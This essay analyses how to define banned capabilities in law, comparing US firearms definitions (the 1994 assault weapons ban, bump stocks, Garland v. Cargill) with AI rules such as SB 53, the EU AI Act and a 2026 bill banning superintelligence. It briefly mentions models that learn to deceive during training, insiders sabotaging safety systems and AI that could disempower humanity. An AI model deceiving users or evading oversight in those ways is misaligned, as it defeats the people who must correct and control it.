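This objection applies to laws that impose duties in advance on everyone who uses AI for some purpose, but it has little force against laws that punish people for harm they have done. Ball had drawn this distinction a year earlier in his Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024). He separated rules on models and rules on each anticipated use from rules on conduct, which treat fraud the same way whatever technology the offender used. At the time, he preferred conduct rules, which are mostly intent rules and outcome rules.

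Ball illustrated the difference with the EU's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI had just shown a model inferring a man's mood through a phone camera, and Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European schools. People may lawfully read each other's faces, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing it. One possible reason is that a system could record every pupil's expression all day, while a teacher only glances at a few faces. A law based only on whether a person could lawfully do the same thing will not cover harms that come from doing it on a much larger scale.

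Ball was replying to Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that regulating by use often has a far broader scope than regulating a particular technology. In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be Hammond agrees that conduct rules would be better than the EU's approach but says they are broader in scope than oversight of a few laboratories. Conduct rules are broader, but the number of people a law covers is a poor measure of its burden, since the law against murder covers everyone and requires no paperwork from people who obey it.

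Relying on conduct rules means intervening late, which brings back the problems of deterrence and irreversible harm that lead people to propose capability restrictions. A narrow ban on one use can avoid some of the delay, since the police may step in when someone starts to probe a hospital's network without permission, before anything fails. Such a ban also doesn't require everyone else to file an annual report.

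### Regulating the company

In a proposal published with the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it and focus less on particular models and uses. They would leave other rules in place, including the criminal law on fraud and abuse, and they don't consider how to regulate narrow systems such as facial recognition.

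They think rules on use come too late for some of the risks specific to frontier models. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers generally won't be able to detect this and may be deceived themselves. Legislators would also have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology that may create new kinds of work. But rules on models have a weakness too. They are usually triggered by the amount of computation used in training, which is an increasingly poor proxy for what a model can do. A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous skill, but developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

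A rule that applies to a whole company can address dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, the company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the combination could be riskier than either alone.

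Their sample wording first defines the relevant research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reaching general abilities similar to or better than a person's. It then defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

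Suppose a developer spends $700 million in 2026 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2027. The law would cover it from the start of 2027 because of that budget. If it spent the whole budget, the law would still cover it throughout 2028, even if it had cut its research to almost nothing by then. A revenue test such as the one in SB 53 could miss this company, because a young developer may raise and spend billions before it sells much.

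Ball and Ramakrishnan give $1 billion as an example threshold, and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on computing or combine a spending test with a test of the model. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because companies change more slowly than models and legislators without technical training can follow the changes. It would also spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on a few firms. However, the wording doesn't entirely avoid the problem of defining capabilities, because a regulator deciding which spending counts has to judge what the research is for and whether its goal is something like human reasoning. That is easy with OpenAI but harder with a carmaker that spends heavily on driving software.

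The proposal borrows from the regulation of banks and insurers. American law often regulates such firms as a whole, with requirements that vary by characteristics such as size, whereas it approves medicines one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can happen after a product is sold. A medicine on a pharmacy shelf will not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, but a bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

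The comparison suits a company that runs a model on its own servers for hundreds of millions of people, because a new way around the safeguards could affect all of them at once. It suits open-weight models much less well, since the developer cannot recall the copies, and the developer's good management will not protect anyone from a person who alters one.

### Who would escape, and what the rest would have to do

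A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, such as in banking and labour law. The attempt would also be conspicuous because so few firms can build frontier models.

They give more weight to the worry that small firms will acquire dangerous models. Maldonado notes that developers can derive a smaller model from a more capable one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. A firm with a budget of $20 million might adapt an open-weight model until it could break into hospital networks, and a $1 billion trigger would not apply to that firm. Rules on use and intent would apply, but only after somebody tried to use the model that way.

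If such capabilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a separate regime for companies behind the frontier, provided there were few enough to supervise. If there were too many, governments might turn to strict rules on possessing and using powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would also favor heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate risky systems behind the frontier in general.

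Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the companies covered by the law would have to do, and say they might disagree with each other about the details. The lightest version would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities it discovers. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. Under the strictest, the government could license and inspect AI laboratories as it does nuclear power plants.

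The proposal to regulate companies has an advantage when the law requires regular disclosure. Under a law that applies to each new model, lawyers have to decide whether an altered model is new. A company that reports every few months on everything it is training or running doesn't need to settle that, though it still needs to find out what its systems can do. If the law also forbade the company to release a system able to break into a defended network, that rule would be a capability restriction, and someone would have to define the forbidden skill and test for it.

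## How weapon laws define a banned feature

The US Congress has defined forbidden guns in two different ways. In 1934 it defined machine guns by how they fire, and in 1994 it defined "semiautomatic assault weapons" by model names and visible parts. A semi-automatic gun fires one bullet per trigger pull and then loads the next automatically, while a machine gun keeps firing as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. The 1934 definition worked for decades before new accessories got around it, but the 1994 definition had problems from the start.

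### The 1994 ban, part by part

In 1989, a man with a semi-automatic version of the AK-47 killed five children in a schoolyard in Stockton, California. After several years of debate, Congress passed the assault weapons ban, which took effect on 13 September 1994 and prohibited the manufacture, transfer and possession of the guns it covered.

The definition in the federal assault weapons ban began with a list of named guns. The list, preserved in the United States Code Annotated (*18 U.S.C.A. § 921*), has nine entries, including Kalashnikovs from three makers, the Colt AR-15, and shotguns with a revolving cylinder. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department, counts 18 models and variations plus the revolving shotguns. *Semiautomatic Assault Weapon (SAW) Ban* (2004), a set of questions and answers from ATF,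 the federal firearms bureau, counts 19 named firearms. The two figures agree if each maker's Kalashnikovs count as one model, because the first eight entries then come to 18 and the shotguns make 19. By December 1997, ATF had identified 118 prohibited variations of model and calibre.

The law also covered "copies or duplicates" of the named guns. An earlier draft would have banned "substantial substitutes" as well, but legislators dropped those words to broaden support for the bill. Federal authorities then focused on exact copies. A rifle that differed slightly from an AR-15 therefore fell outside this part of the ban, and its legality depended on the features test.

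For rifles, the test applied to semi-automatics that could take a detachable magazine, the container that feeds ammunition into the gun. Such a rifle was an assault weapon if it had at least two of these features:

- a folding or telescoping stock (the part that rests against the shoulder)
- a pistol grip that "protrudes conspicuously" below the firing mechanism
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, which reduces the flash at the muzzle, or a threaded barrel designed to take one
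- a grenade launcher

Congress wrote similar two-feature tests for pistols and shotguns. One of the listed pistol features was an unloaded weight of 50 ounces or more.

A separate provision banned large-capacity magazines, defined as those that held more than 10 rounds or could readily be converted to hold more. This affected a larger share of the market than the ban on guns. Koper and colleagues calculate that about 40% of semi-automatic handgun models and most semi-automatic rifle models on sale before the ban came with such a magazine or had a version that did.

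Guns and magazines made before the ban stayed legal to own and sell. Americans already had roughly 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines. The law also exempted 661 types of rifle and shotgun by name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, along with semi-automatic rifles that could not accept a magazine of more than five rounds. Congress set the ban to expire after ten years. Bills to renew it failed, and it ended on 13 September 2004.

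### What removing one part changed

Suppose a manufacturer in 1995 designed a new semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. The rifle was not on the list and did not copy anything on it, but it had two of the listed features. The manufacturer then left off the bayonet mount.

| | With the bayonet mount | Without the bayonet mount |
|---|---|---|
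| Listed features | Pistol grip and bayonet mount | Pistol grip |
| Status under the 1994 ban | Prohibited | Lawful |
| Shots for each squeeze of the trigger | One | One |
| Ammunition and firing mechanism | As designed | Unchanged |
| Magazines it can take | Old ones of any size, new ones of up to 10 rounds | Unchanged |

Removing a rifle's bayonet mount would matter only to someone who wanted to attach a bayonet. The Colt Match Target H-Bar, a real rifle, came about in much the same way. Koper and colleagues describe it as essentially identical to the banned AR-15, except that it lacked accessories such as the flash suppressor, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. It kept the pistol grip and could take magazines made for the AR-15 or the army's M-16.

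They conclude that the ban selected guns by features that "have little to do with the weapons' operation". Assault weapons did not differ from other semi-automatics that remained legal in firing mechanism, ammunition or the ability to take a detachable magazine. They consider the large magazine the part most important to how such guns work, and the law dealt with it separately. The features were a proxy for the ability to shoot many people quickly, but a rifle could still have that ability without them.

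That finding concerns the gun's mechanism, but supporters of the ban also considered the shooter. They argue that a pistol grip on a rifle helps the shooter keep control while firing many rounds quickly, even from the hip. A folding stock makes a rifle easier to hide, and a flash suppressor helps conceal someone shooting at night.

Critics regard most of these features as ordinary ergonomics. In *"Assault Weapon" Bans*, a speech defending gun rights, Smith compares adjustable stocks to shoe sizes, since they let tall and short people use the same rifle. Other opponents told Congress's researchers that a pistol grip merely suits the position of the barrel and stock.

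The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Smith himself points out that these features make a rifle easier to shoot accurately, and that helps a murderer as much as a target shooter. The remaining dispute is about how much danger the extra control adds, and Koper and colleagues did not know whether removing all the military-style features would bring any measurable benefit beyond limiting magazines. A bayonet mount is harder to defend as a proxy because it doesn't help anyone shoot.

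### Fewer features, longer lists or smaller magazines

Several states have tried to make the features test stricter. The Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* found that eleven states and the District of Columbia had assault weapons bans in late 2025. In seven of these twelve jurisdictions, including California and New York, one listed feature is enough to make a gun an assault weapon. Four require two, and New Jersey relies on a list of models.

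The example rifle without its bayonet mount would still be illegal in New York because of its pistol grip. The manufacturer would also have to change the grip, which might make the rifle more awkward to hold, but it would still be a semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine. A one-feature test is harder to comply with than a two-feature test, but it relies on the same proxy.

From 1989 the federal government banned imports of semi-automatic rifles with any one of several military features. Foreign makers modified their rifles to comply, and in 1998 the Clinton administration barred another 58 models because they could take large magazines made for military rifles. Officials had moved from regulating a rifle's outward features to regulating how much ammunition it could hold. Some observers found it odd that the 1998 rule did not apply to similar rifles made in the United States.

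A list of banned models gives certainty, because an owner or a police officer can look up the name. But it goes out of date with every new model, and it can treat two nearly identical guns differently. In a 2018 essay for The Regulatory Review, the gun-rights scholar David Kopel cites a federal appeals court that called bans by name "fundamentally irrational". Some states let an official add models to the list, which avoids the delay but gives the official a great deal of power. A 1989 Senate bill would have let the Treasury Secretary declare any semi-automatic firearm an assault weapon, and Kopel objects that this could have covered most handguns.

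A limit on magazine size is simpler. All twelve jurisdictions have one, set at 10 rounds everywhere except Delaware, where it is 17. Colorado, Oregon and Vermont also limit magazines, but have no general ban on assault weapons. The number of rounds in a magazine determines how many shots someone can fire before reloading, so it affects the danger much more directly than a bayonet mount does. A manufacturer can comply only by making the magazine smaller, which is what the legislature wanted. Choosing between 10 and 17 is still a judgement, and courts may have to decide when a magazine is "readily" convertible. The limit also doesn't prevent a person from carrying several magazines.

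### Bans that catch harmless guns

A definition can also cover too much. Kopel's essay in The Regulatory Review gives several examples. A 1990 New Jersey law treated semi-automatic air guns and paintball guns as assault weapons until a federal court struck down that part. A 2013 Colorado bill defined assault weapons as all firearms except handguns, shotguns and bolt-action rifles. That definition would have included single-shot rifles, which were first sold in the seventeenth century. One of Senator Feinstein's bills would have banned a shotgun that John Kerry used for trap shooting during his 2004 presidential campaign, because its stock has a small protrusion that improves the grip.

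Kopel opposes these bans, and most of his examples are proposals rather than laws. But they show how easily a drafter can go wrong even when the definition uses a precise physical measurement. A 2003 Illinois bill would have outlawed firearms with a bore wider than half an inch. That would have covered every shotgun except the smallest kind.

In 1994, Congress tried to avoid banning ordinary rifles by exempting hundreds of hunting and sporting guns by name. It also banned rifles with two listed features rather than one, which kept more ordinary rifles legal but also more of the dangerous ones. A stricter test based on the same features would ban more of both. A legislature can reduce both kinds of error only by measuring something closer to the danger, as the limit on magazine capacity does.

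### "A single function of the trigger"

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun by what it does rather than how it looks. The definition covers any weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot", with no reloading by hand, "by a single function of the trigger", so it applies to new models as soon as they are built.

The difficulty came from an accessory called a bump stock, which replaces a semi-automatic rifle's ordinary stock. It lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth with the recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly bumps against the shooter's stationary finger. An ordinary person with an AR-15 can fire about 60 rounds a minute. A bump stock raises the rate to between 400 and 800, compared with 700 to 950 for the army's M-16. In October 2017 a man with bump stocks on his rifles fired into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than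 500.

The firearms bureau had decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, it reversed itself and in 2018 ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in within 90 days. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the bureau had exceeded its powers.

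Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" to mean the trigger's physical movement. On a rifle with a bump stock, the trigger still has to move back, release and reset for every shot, so each shot results from a separate function. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with his other hand.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, took "a single function of the trigger" to mean what the shooter does to start the gun firing. He pulls the trigger once and then keeps up the pressure, as he would with an M-16, except that he presses the gun forward instead of holding the trigger back. History also supported her reading. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the words in 1934, used "a single function of the trigger" and "a single pull of the trigger" interchangeably. Cargill's own lawyer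 agreed that Congress chose "function" to cover triggers that a person pushes as well as those he pulls, but the majority's reading of the word made the definition narrower.

Justice Alito joined the majority but thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no "material difference" between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. In his view the text was clear and the remedy was to amend it. The machine guns of 1934 fired continuously with a single movement of the trigger, so either feature could have defined them. The law used the trigger movement, so it did not cover a rifle with a bump stock, which fires continuously but moves the trigger for each shot.

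A ban on AI models that can break into a network "without human help" could fail in the same way if a later system needed a person to click a button at each step. A court would have to decide whether the clicks counted as help, a question similar to the one the justices disagreed on about the forward push.

Better wording is hard to find. The Supreme Court noted that Congress could have tied the definition to a weapon's rate of fire. But the rate depends partly on the shooter, since a professional can fire an unmodified AR-15 at 180 rounds a minute, three times as fast as an ordinary person. Some people can also reproduce the effect of a bump stock by hand. A limit on the rate of fire would therefore need a standard shooter or a standard test. After the Las Vegas shooting, members of Congress introduced bills that would instead have banned devices designed to make semi-automatic rifles fire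 faster, but none became law.

### The dispute over forced-reset triggers

The Cargill decision soon affected another device, the forced-reset trigger, which mechanically returns to its starting position after each shot. The government argued for years that these triggers turn rifles into machine guns because steady pressure from one finger keeps the gun firing, according to KRGV's *Justice Department deal ends a ban on an aftermarket trigger*. At the Supreme Court, Cargill's lawyer had placed forced-reset triggers among the "harder cases". In July 2024 a federal court in Texas applied Cargill and held that two such products were not machine guns.

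The Department of Justice (2025) announced on 16 May 2025 that it had settled with Rare Breed Triggers, the largest seller. The settlement ended the government's appeal in the Texas case and two other lawsuits. The company promised not to design the triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against imitators. Courthouse News reports that the agreement stops the government from treating the devices as machine-gun conversions unless they are designed for handguns, and requires it to return those it had seized. The two sides negotiated the handgun exception, which has no basis in the wording of the 1934 definition because that definition applies to "any weapon".

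More than a dozen states sued to stop the government from returning forced reset triggers. They dropped the case in April 2026, after the government kept its promise not to send triggers back to those states, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026). The Washington State Attorney General's Office says Rare Breed has confirmed it will not sell them there.

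Congress did not change the definition during these disputes. The firearms bureau first allowed bump stocks and then banned them, and it banned forced-reset triggers before the government backed down. Owners had to follow the bureau's current reading or risk prosecution, though the courts later rejected that reading. A functional definition can cover devices that nobody had thought of when it was written, but people may not know for years whether it covers a particular one.

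Federal law on these weapons is still changing. In October 2026, the Justice Department said it would stop enforcing some provisions of the 1934 Act after a judge declared large parts of it unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*. A 1986 law separately bans the sale of new machine guns to civilians.

In a notice updated in May 2026, ATF tells owners that possessing the two triggers in the Texas case does not violate federal law, but that some states prohibit such devices. The warning also matters to sellers. Knighton (2026), in *Texas Man Arrested for Selling Forced-Reset Triggers in Florida*, reported an arrest that November even though the triggers were legal under federal law.

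## Can a banned AI capability be defined and measured?

A legislature can define a banned AI capability in three ways. It can describe the ability in words, as Congress described machine guns in 1934. It can set a threshold for something easy to check, usually the amount of computation used to train the model. Or it can set a cutoff score on a test of what the model can do. The broadest AI bill before Congress in 2026 uses both a description and a computation threshold.

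### Superintelligence in words

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system able to plan how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

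Before the bill was introduced, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, proposed in an outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. In the introduced bill, a system has to exceed human ability, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This excludes systems that only match people, but somebody still has to decide which people to compare them with and how to count domains.

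How an evaluator counts domains can alone determine whether a model qualifies as superintelligent. Suppose a model beats people in 12 of 27 domains, or 44%, and programming is one of the 12. If the evaluator splits programming into ten separate languages and the model wins in each, it beats people in 21 of 36 domains, or 58%, and now qualifies as superintelligent even though the model itself is the same.

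The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the ban partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls the ban "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and fears that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He was responding to the plan the sponsors announced on 3 September, but his objection applies equally to the bill's wording as introduced.

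The definition based on disempowering humanity is much more closely related to the danger than a bayonet mount was, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it. Evaluators could measure a system's skill at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. They would then have to judge whether those skills add up to the ability to overthrow a government, and competent evaluators might well disagree.

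The bill also covers systems that meet neither definition. According to Reason, its term for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and it names six such traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes a company's internal use. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these abilities from the list:

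- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. If the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that a better memory is a precursor too. If the list is complete, each trait has to be precise enough to apply on its own, and some are very broad. "Deceiving humans", for example, covers a poker program that bluffs. A court would probably exempt the poker program, perhaps by reading "deceiving humans" together with "could lead to", but it would then have to decide what could lead to superintelligence.

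### Would the bill outlaw today's coding models?

The research trait is the hardest one for the industry to avoid. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory describes an experiment, and a coding model writes the training code, starts the run, fixes the errors and summarises the results. The engineer decides which experiments are worth doing and whether to believe the results. It is unclear whether this model has the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research.

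If "the process" means the whole process, the model does not automate research as long as people choose the questions. If automating part of it is enough, the model plainly qualifies, but so does a simple script that starts training runs overnight, and engineers have long used such scripts. A court would need a reading between these two, and it is hard to see what in the bill's wording would support one.

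"Greatly accelerate" at least suggests a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it has raised the rate of progress by between 50% and 100%. Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great", but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

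METR's estimate also concerns a model used by a company with thousands of specialised chips and a large research staff. The same model would accelerate research very little on a student's laptop. The capability therefore depends partly on the laboratory, although the bill treats it as a property of the system.

In announcing the bill, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories use now. Critics regard this as a serious defect, but the sponsors think present systems are the problem. Casar said on 3 September, in a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On that view, the bill's definition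 must cover at least some existing models.

The two sides thus largely agree on what the research trait covers, but disagree about whether existing models are dangerous enough to ban. A separate drafting problem is how the ban on traits fits with the rest of the bill. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations and ends once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan reports. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter. But the ban on precursor traits appears to have no such end. Read literally, it would mean that even a company with a charter could build very little, because almost any frontier model can help with AI research.

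Under the sponsors' outline, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect existing systems to survive in a reduced form. That is conceivable for some kinds of hacking, but much less so for AI research, because most of the work in an AI experiment is ordinary programming. A model that could not do that work would be of little use to other software companies.

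The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. A laboratory director who has read METR's estimate and keeps using the model could hardly deny being aware of the risk. The ban on possession might also apply to a programmer who has downloaded an open-weight coding model. Recklessness usually concerns facts, so a prosecutor would have to show that the programmer was aware of what the model might be able to do. Her uncertainty about the legal meaning of "automate" would probably not excuse her.

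In early November 2026 Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He later suggested a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a skinny bill would still need a definition.

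Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control them. The wording would exempt narrow tools, as well as systems that are significantly below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers would have to prove safety, so a regulator would not have to prove that a system is superintelligent. Comparing two models is also easier than comparing one model with humanity. But the frontier moves, so a system too advanced to be exempt this year could become exempt next year because a rival had built a better one.

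### Counting operations

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments about words. Training a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a developer can count them. For the usual kind of language model, there is a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the threshold for the pause in S. 5493, but well under half of the 10^26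 threshold in American state laws.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of that period, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a typical training run. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 chips would take about 29 days. Only a wealthy organisation can do this, which is much of the reason the threshold appeals to legislators.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Nothing in particular changes in a model at that point. The order set a far lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

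Computation is a proxy for capability. Researchers have found that models predict text better, in a fairly regular way, as developers increase computation along with data and model size. Computation is much more loosely linked to any particular skill, such as designing a virus. In this respect a compute threshold is weaker than a limit on magazine size, because 10^26 operations may produce a model that is excellent or mediocre at hacking, depending on the data and the method.

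The main American and European proposals use the number for different purposes:

| Law or bill | Trigger | Main consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits, possible lawsuits by the state | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
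| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety plan and incident reports | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| S. 5493 | 10^25 operations or more | Pause on development | Introduced in September 2026 |

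### The veto of SB 1047 and the case of o1-mini

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

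These two complaints call for different changes to the law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the threshold is too high or measures the wrong thing, whereas if the setting determines the danger, the state should regulate uses and hardly needs a threshold. Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide, but a law's failure to cover small models is not usually a reason to leave the largest ones unregulated too, unless the law would make the public less cautious.

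Seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI had released a model, o1-mini, that supported his point about size. OpenAI described it as smaller than o1-preview, which came out the same day, and priced it 80% lower. On a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, o1-mini scored 70% and o1-preview scored 45%. OpenAI had trained both to work through a problem at length before answering, and had specialised o1-mini in science, mathematics and programming. On questions that need broad factual knowledge, o1-mini did worse than larger models.

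OpenAI has not published how much computation either model took to train, so the case shows that a smaller model can beat a larger one at a particular skill, but only suggests that a model trained with less computation can beat one trained with more. It also matters which skill a legislator is worried about. A small model that reasons well but knows little biology may be of limited use to someone making a pathogen and still help someone find flaws in software.

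Computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 1.25 × 10^25. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. Growing budgets would also bring more developers above the threshold, including some whose models were no longer unusual.

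SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept the 10^26 figure but imposed lighter duties. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, tried to address smaller models by also covering those made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, but New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

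The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations but allows exceptions in both directions. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results, training data and number of users. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026.

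Designation is a sensible way to cover models like o1-mini, provided that someone notices them. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to such models. But developers cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models, so the rule loses some of the certainty that made computation attractive as a measure.

### What counts as training

Counting operations is simple only after everyone agrees which ones to count. SB 53 includes operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes operations from activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training examples written by another model).

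Reinforcement learning shows why this matters. A developer gives the model a problem, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the parameters. If a model's initial training used 8 × 10^25 operations, and its reinforcement learning used 2 × 10^25 for attempts and 1 × 10^25 for adjustments, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 when the attempts count, which is above California's threshold, and 9 × 10^25 when they don't, which is below it.

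Distillation, in which a small model trains on examples written by a larger one, raises a harder question about which computation to count. The small model's total might include only the operations used to write the examples, or also the operations used to train the larger model, which could be 2 × 10^26. Counting both would bring thousands of minor models under the law, because so many developers now train on text from frontier models. Leaving out the larger model's training would let a small model gain much of the larger model's skill while almost none of that model's computation counted toward the small model's total.

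Modified open-weight models pose another difficulty. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than most businesses could afford. The rule avoids treating ordinary users as providers, but a modification well below the threshold can still change what a model will do in a dangerous field.

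A model also uses computation each time it answers. Because o1-mini and its successors perform better when they use more of it, part of their ability comes from computation that no training threshold counts. A legislature could limit computation per answer, but customers can ask again, or run many copies and pick the best result.

### What a test score shows

Capability evaluations measure the skill more directly. Evaluators may ask a model hard questions about virology, or place it in an isolated network and record whether it breaks into the other machines. The rule against models that can "break into a defended network without human help" becomes testable only after someone chooses the network, its defences, the model's tools, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as "can".

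A successful break-in shows that a model can break into at least that network, but a failure is harder to interpret. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. After 100 failures, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. A criminal who pays for 1,000 attempts at a 1% chance each should expect about ten successes. The law would therefore have to set a maximum success rate, and evaluators would have to pay for enough attempts to detect models that exceed it.

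Results also depend heavily on the tools a model is given. In 2024 Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in public software. When the model received the relevant files as text and had to write a correction in one attempt, it fixed 1.3% of the faults. With SWE-agent, a program that let it search through files, edit them and run tests, it fixed 12.5%. Both scores are very low by 2026 standards, but the gap between them matters for a legal test, because a limit of 10% would have banned the model only if it was tested with SWE-agent.

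Such improvements can be cheap. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. Most of them raised performance on the relevant benchmark by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An evaluator who tests a model before release can't try techniques invented later.

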